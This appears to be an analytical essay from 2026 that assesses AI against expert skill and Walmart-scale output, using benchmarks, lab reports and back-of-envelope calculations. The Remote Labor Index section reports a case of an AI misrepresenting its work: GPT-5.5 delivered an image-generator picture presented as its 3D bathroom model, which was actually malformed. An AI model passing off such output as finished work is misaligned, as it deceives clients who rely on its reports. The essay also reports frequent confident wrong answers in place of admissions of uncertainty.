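The leading models often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Most published scores compare the models only with each other. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports a record score of 170 in mathematics for GPT-6 Astra. In software engineering, it scored 164, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports scores on another index of coding agents, 67 for GPT-6 Astra and 70 for Claude Fable 5.1.

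METR measures tasks by how long they take experts, which allows a comparison with humans, but critics doubt that its results apply to ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, examined how long a task AI can complete with 80% success inside OpenAI and Google. He found that estimates based on benchmarks were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. A benchmark estimate of 33 hours of expert work would therefore correspond to one hour inside OpenAI.

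Naam's comparison is a good warning against treating benchmark tasks as typical of real work, which is messier and depends on knowledge that nobody has written down. However, his benchmark figures are estimates converted from Epoch AI's index into METR's hours, so some of the gap may come from the conversion. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. AI probably exceeds a competent programmer on well-specified tasks, but there is much less evidence that it does so on long projects with unclear goals.

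### Diagnosis and persuasion

Microsoft tested its medical system MAI-DxO and a group of generalist physicians on simulated patients. Both started with little information and had to ask questions and order tests before naming a disease. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the AI was right 83% of the time and physicians with reference materials were right 36% of the time, according to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

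The hard cases are somewhat unfair to the physicians, since in practice a generalist would refer many of them to a specialist. The emergency cases test ordinary competence better, and the AI led by 33 points on those too. AI seems to exceed expert skill in diagnosis, but this result does not extend to medicine as a whole, because physicians also examine and treat patients, which a simulation leaves out.

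AI is also ahead in persuasion, where answers are less obviously checkable. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations. This is among the best human comparisons in any domain because the opponents were skilled persuaders and the donations were real money.

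### Professional tasks

GDPval, a test made by OpenAI, covers the most occupations, with tasks from 44. Nearly all the tasks are desk work, such as drafting a legal document or building a spreadsheet. Experienced professionals compare the AI's work with another professional's without knowing which is which. By December 2025, according to OpenAI, they had rated GPT-5.2's work at least as good as the professional's in 70.9% of comparisons. That figure includes ties, so the share in which the AI's work was better is lower.

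OpenAI reported no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra, as EconoTimes (2026) noted. Artificial Analysis runs its own version, in which models compete with each other for a rating like those of chess players. There GPT-6 Astra scored about 80 points *below* its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In the standard formula for such ratings, the newer model would win only about 39% of comparisons with the older one:

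1 / (1 + 10^(80/400)) ≈ 0.39

GPT-6 Astra gained about 80 points on a different test, which uses projects that last several weeks and involve thousands of files. A model can therefore break records in mathematics while getting worse at some office tasks. These ratings compare models only with each other, so the drop doesn't mean that GPT-6 Astra fell below the professionals.

### Physical work

Robots are much further behind. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), Artificial Analysis had language models control a simulated humanoid robot in ten tasks. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. That would be a poor score for a healthy adult at most everyday physical tasks, and an electrician's or a surgeon's work takes far more skill.

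Specialized systems do better at narrow jobs. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) reports that a humanoid robot picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. That trial covered one repetitive job, which is much narrower than the range of work a skilled tradesperson does in unfamiliar buildings and with unfamiliar equipment.

### Whether benchmarks hide the failures

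Many people who use AI would object that it can solve a research problem and then make a mistake no professional would make. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., 2026) argues that ordinary benchmarks measure a model's best performance and hide its worst. It tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, built from questions that some model had got wrong. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on one try, but their average fell to 86% when they had to be right every time across repeated tries and close variants of the same question.

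Independent errors alone could explain a fall of that size. A model with a 3% chance of error on each try would get five in a row right with probability 0.97⁵, which is also about 86%. A person with the same error rate would do no better, but people find these questions easy, so most experts would presumably make fewer errors.

The forecast compares AI with experts, who also make mistakes, so AI doesn't have to be perfect. In Microsoft's study, the physicians missed 53% of the typical emergency cases and the AI missed 20%. Pointing to experts' mistakes is a good defense of AI on hard problems, where it often makes fewer mistakes than people. The defense is weaker on easy problems, especially visual ones. In the study by Kelly and colleagues, visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with it than with text.

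Experts also tend to say when they don't know something. According to Artificial Analysis, when GPT-6 Astra fails to answer a factual question correctly, it gives a wrong answer 51% of the time instead of saying it doesn't know. That is much better than GPT-5.6 Sol's 92%, but it is still a serious weakness in professions where clients rely on the answers.

Scores also depend on the software around the model. EconoTimes reports that ARC Prize recorded 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-3 with the standard setup and 99.9% with one adapted to OpenAI's system. OpenAI's own publication, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives only the higher figure. Someone judging the forecast can reasonably count the higher score, as long as the people who built the adapted setup didn't do the expert part of the work themselves.

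### What counts as a domain

If "domains" means academic fields, AI probably exceeds expert skill in most of them at answering difficult questions, but not yet at original research. OpenAI reported in September 2024 that o1 was more accurate than people with doctorates on a test of physics, chemistry and biology. The evidence for research skill is strong only in mathematics and theoretical computer science, where a proof can be the whole result. Chemists and historians also need experiments or archives, and AI has made no comparable series of discoveries in their fields.

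For desk occupations, the answer depends on whether AI is judged on tasks or whole jobs. AI matches or beats professionals in most GDPval comparisons, though ties make it hard to say how often it is strictly better. GDPval gives the AI a clear assignment with the necessary files, whereas a real job includes finding out what the assignment should be, remembering last month's decisions and noticing that a client has misunderstood something. AI is probably past the threshold on separate, well-specified tasks in most desk occupations, but Naam's figures suggest that it isn't on whole jobs.

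The answer is most clearly no if all occupations are counted. Without capable robots, AI would have to exceed experts in nearly all desk jobs to make up for the physical ones. In the earlier invented example, it would need 85% of desk jobs. If the standard is the whole job, AI has not clearly exceeded experts in even half of them. If well-specified tasks are enough, the evidence still falls short, because GDPval's 70.9% is the share of comparisons that AI won or tied, and it doesn't show how many occupations AI won in.

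## Whether AI does as much work as one of the largest companies

The output condition is harder to score than the skill condition because people and AI do much of their work together and nobody records who did what. AI had probably met the condition by December 2026 if all the time it saves people counts as its output, but probably not if only the work it finishes by itself counts.

### Walmart as a yardstick

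In 2023 the American retailer Walmart had the highest revenue of any company in the world. It reported revenue of $611 billion for the fiscal year that ended that January and had about 2.1 million employees (Walmart, 2023).

Revenue exaggerates how much work Walmart does, because most of it pays for goods that other companies made. Value added leaves those purchases out. Walmart doesn't publish its value added, but its pay, profits and depreciation probably add up to around $100 billion. Both measures also rise and fall with prices. Walmart (2024) reported revenue of $648 billion a year later with about the same number of employees.

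Hours are a more direct measure of work, though Walmart doesn't publish those either. If the average employee works 1,600 hours a year, which allows for part-time staff, the total is 3.36 billion hours. Many of those hours are spent stocking shelves and serving customers, while AI mostly does desk work, which pays better. Walmart put its average US wage in early 2023 at a little over $17.50 an hour. At that wage, its employees' time costs about $59 billion a year, which would buy 840 million hours of skilled desk work at an assumed $70 an hour. So AI would have to do 3.36 billion hours of work to match Walmart's hours, or 840 million hours of skilled desk work to match the value of its labour.

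Choosing another company would change these thresholds. In 2023, Apple had a higher market value than Walmart but less than a tenth as many employees.

The revenue of AI companies is a poor measure of how much work AI does. If AI did that $59 billion worth of work at a tenth of the human price, its sellers would take in about $6 billion, or 1% of Walmart's revenue, and their customers would keep the rest of the value. If competition then halved the price, revenue would halve too, even though AI was doing the same amount of work. Revenue can also overstate the work, since customers pay for failed attempts and for chatbots they use for fun.

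### An estimate in hours

The condition is very easy to meet if assisted work counts. Walmart's 3.36 billion working hours a year are about 65 million a week. If a billion people use AI in a typical week, a cautious round number for late 2026, AI would match that total by saving each of them four minutes a week. If only 300 million of them use it for work, it would have to save each of those users 13 minutes.

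This way of counting is too broad, however. Spreadsheets and search engines also save hundreds of millions of people a few minutes a week, so they would have met the condition long before 2023. OpenAI can't have meant that, and it wrote that AI systems would "carry out" the activity.

The best figures on how much work agents do come from OpenAI. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that in mid-August 2026, agents in the company's research organization ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Over 230 working days a year, that is 713 agent-workdays per researcher. Walmart's total is 420 million workdays a year. If an agent gets as much done in a workday as a person, matching that total would take about 590,000 people using agents as heavily as OpenAI's researchers do.

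That last assumption could be wrong in either direction. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. But they often fail. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. If only 46% of the agents' time counts, the number of heavy users needed rises to 1.3 million.

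| What counts as AI's work | To match Walmart's 3.36 billion hours | To match 840 million skilled hours |
|---|---|---|
| Time saved by a billion users | 4 minutes a week each | 1 minute a week each |
| Time saved by 300 million users at work | 13 minutes a week each | 3 minutes a week each |
| All the time agents run | 590,000 heavy users | 147,000 heavy users |
| 46% of the time agents run | 1.3 million heavy users | 320,000 heavy users |

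Nobody has published a count of people who use agents this heavily, and OpenAI's researchers are an extreme group. Their median use is more than $600 of AI a day at customer prices, or about $138,000 a year. At that rate, 320,000 heavy users would need $44 billion of AI a year, and 1.3 million would need about $180 billion. The smaller number of users is imaginable for the world's software industry, but the larger would cost three times as much as Walmart's labour. AI therefore probably did not meet the strict version of the condition in 2026, although it may have been within a factor of ten of doing so.

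### What agents finish on their own

The Remote Labor Index tests whether an AI agent can replace a freelancer. According to The Decoder, it consists of 240 real projects, worth $144,000 in total, in fields such as architecture, animation, data analysis and web design. The agent receives the client's brief and files and has up to 24 hours on a computer with more than 30 professional programs. Human judges then compare its work with a paid professional's, and the agent succeeds if they decide a client would accept its work as at least as good.

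*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, 2025) reported in October 2025 that the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Less than eight months later, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 succeeded on 15.8%, or 38 projects, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The success rate had risen about sixfold, but Fable 5 still failed on about five in six projects. Some of the failures were hard to spot. When asked to redesign a bathroom, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture that was supposed to show its 3D model. The picture came from an image generator, and the model itself was malformed.

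Cost matters as much as the success rate. The average project was worth $600, and the testers let Fable 5 spend up to $150 on each. If it spent the full $150 every time, then at a success rate of 15.8% each acceptable result would cost about $950, plus the cost of paying someone to identify the acceptable ones. The real figure could be much lower, because a sensible client would give AI only the kinds of project it does well. An agent that does 90% of a project and leaves the rest to a person also gets no credit in the index.

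METR's measurements make agents look much more capable. The group rates software tasks by how long skilled people need for them and fits a curve to the agents' results. In a simple form, the chance that an agent completes a task is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a human expert needs for a task, h is the agent's "time horizon", the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and b sets how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. If b were 1, an agent with a 40-hour horizon would succeed on 80% of ten-hour tasks. The horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the agent works on them.

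The horizon has grown faster than METR's own staff expected. In January 2026 Cotra predicted that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40 (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). By March one model's horizon was already estimated at about 12 hours, though the uncertainty ran from 5.3 to 66. In November METR published results on a new set of longer tasks. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of tasks AI could finish was doubling every 3.6 months. If that rate continued, agents would be able to finish tasks that take a person a working year, about 2,000 hours, by the summer of 2028.

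One statistical criticism barely weakens that projection. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and found that AI has almost as much trouble with a two-minute task as with a 30-minute one. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute ones was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. But above 30 minutes, each doubling of task length seems to be about equally hard, and the best models passed that point long ago.

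The kind of task METR uses is a bigger problem. Its software tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success. It also compares agents with people who are new to the project, not with experienced employees. Agents did poorly when METR added tasks that need judgment. Its researchers found none of the AI-designed tests of AI models useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The idea of a time horizon doesn't apply to the Remote Labor Index, because agents do no worse on projects that took the professionals longer. For example, they can do hours of coding in minutes but can't transcribe a short piece of music.

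The gap is even wider in Naam's comparison with the labs' internal data. He estimated that the best model of September 2026 had a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success, and that this was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of up to about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Some of the requests may have been impossible for anyone to complete, which would make the agents look worse than they are, but that could hardly explain a hundredfold difference.

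### AI research inside the labs

On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of having an AI research intern, which it defined as a system that can do "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

Gear Live (2026) objected that OpenAI had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and graded the result. This is a fair complaint about the evidence, but the definition is reasonable, since human interns also do well-defined tasks under supervision. OpenAI's own figures are mixed. People had to step in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully, and those tasks are much shorter than a few days. In November, the agents still failed three-quarters of the complex coding tasks on the software that runs trained models.

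OpenAI also originally wanted the intern to speed up its researchers significantly. The researchers ran more experiments per person in August than in any month since January 2025, but OpenAI's computing power had also grown. Some human work disappeared, as fewer researchers asked colleagues for technical help and one team stopped holding help sessions. OpenAI therefore seems to have met its goal on time by its own definition, but the system still needs more supervision than a good intern would.

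METR's November study of Anthropic suggested that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress there. The study would be stronger evidence than OpenAI's figures if outsiders could check it, but Anthropic had METR redact much of the report, including what Naam calls the most compelling evidence.

### Jobs and company output

If AI were doing a large company's work, fewer people might be doing it. The evidence so far points to a small effect. In an S&P Global survey, the share of businesses reporting that AI had reduced their number of employees over the past year was 5 percentage points higher than the share reporting that AI had increased it. The forecast gap for 2026 was 2 points. Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) tracked 12 indicators of economic transformation by AI, and in May 2026 seven of them showed no evidence of it. The lab also found that employment trends in an occupation are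 correlated with how much people there use AI to automate tasks, but not with how much they use it as an aid, which supports treating the two kinds of use separately.

If AI is replacing workers, freelance work should show it early, because clients can stop hiring freelancers at any time. Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of UCLA's Anderson School of Management studied 2.26 million contracts on the freelance site Upwork. They found that demand fell by only about 7% in the categories most exposed to chatbots, according to SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026). OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork, found that AI-related projects had larger budgets and took more hours. AI seems to be replacing some freelancers and creating work for others.

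Altman predicted that in 2025 the first agents might "join the workforce" and materially change companies' output. Agents did join in a weak sense that year, mainly as programming tools, but his date for the change in output was at least six months too early. In October 2025 the best agent could complete only 2.5% of freelance projects, and at the beginning of 2026 even the median OpenAI researcher was using coding agents only modestly. Until June 2026, agents in OpenAI's research organization ran for less time than its people worked. If agents hadn't transformed a company that makes them by the end of 2025, they are unlikely to have transformed many others.

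### Slow adoption or a research explosion

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect the economic effects of AI to take decades. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that building useful products is slower than improving AI methods, and that people and organizations are slower still to change how they work. Factories, for example, gained little from electric motors until their owners redesigned the buildings and jobs around them. Kapoor told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that he wasn't surprised to see models fall short on METR's open-ended tasks. Altman has admitted that he underestimated people's inertia, which also supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view.

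The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, expects a much faster change. It expects recursive self-improvement to soon produce systems that can take over whole jobs. A sufficiently capable agent could learn a company's habits as a new employee does, so the company wouldn't have to reorganize around it. The best evidence for this view is the pace of progress in 2026, including METR's doubling time and the possible twofold speed-up at Anthropic. If research went twice as fast from now on, the six and a half years before the deadline would bring as much progress as 13 years at the old rate.

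The main problem for the fast view is that research can only go as fast as its slowest parts. If AI did half of the work instantly and people did the other half at their old speed, the whole would go only twice as fast. Even if AI did 90% of the work instantly, the whole would go only ten times as fast. OpenAI expects computing power and the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the main bottlenecks. Naam also found that the length of the tasks that agents could handle inside OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than *AI 2027* had projected.

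Matching the output of one of the largest companies, however, would take far less change than either side is arguing about. Walmart employs about one in 1,700 of the world's roughly 3.5 billion workers. Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that AI will take decades to transform the economy, it could still do one company's worth of work by 2033. Recursive self-improvement would make that happen sooner but may not be necessary. Agents would mostly have to become cheap, and reliable enough that people stop correcting them on ordinary tasks in a few large industries. They are closest to this in software.
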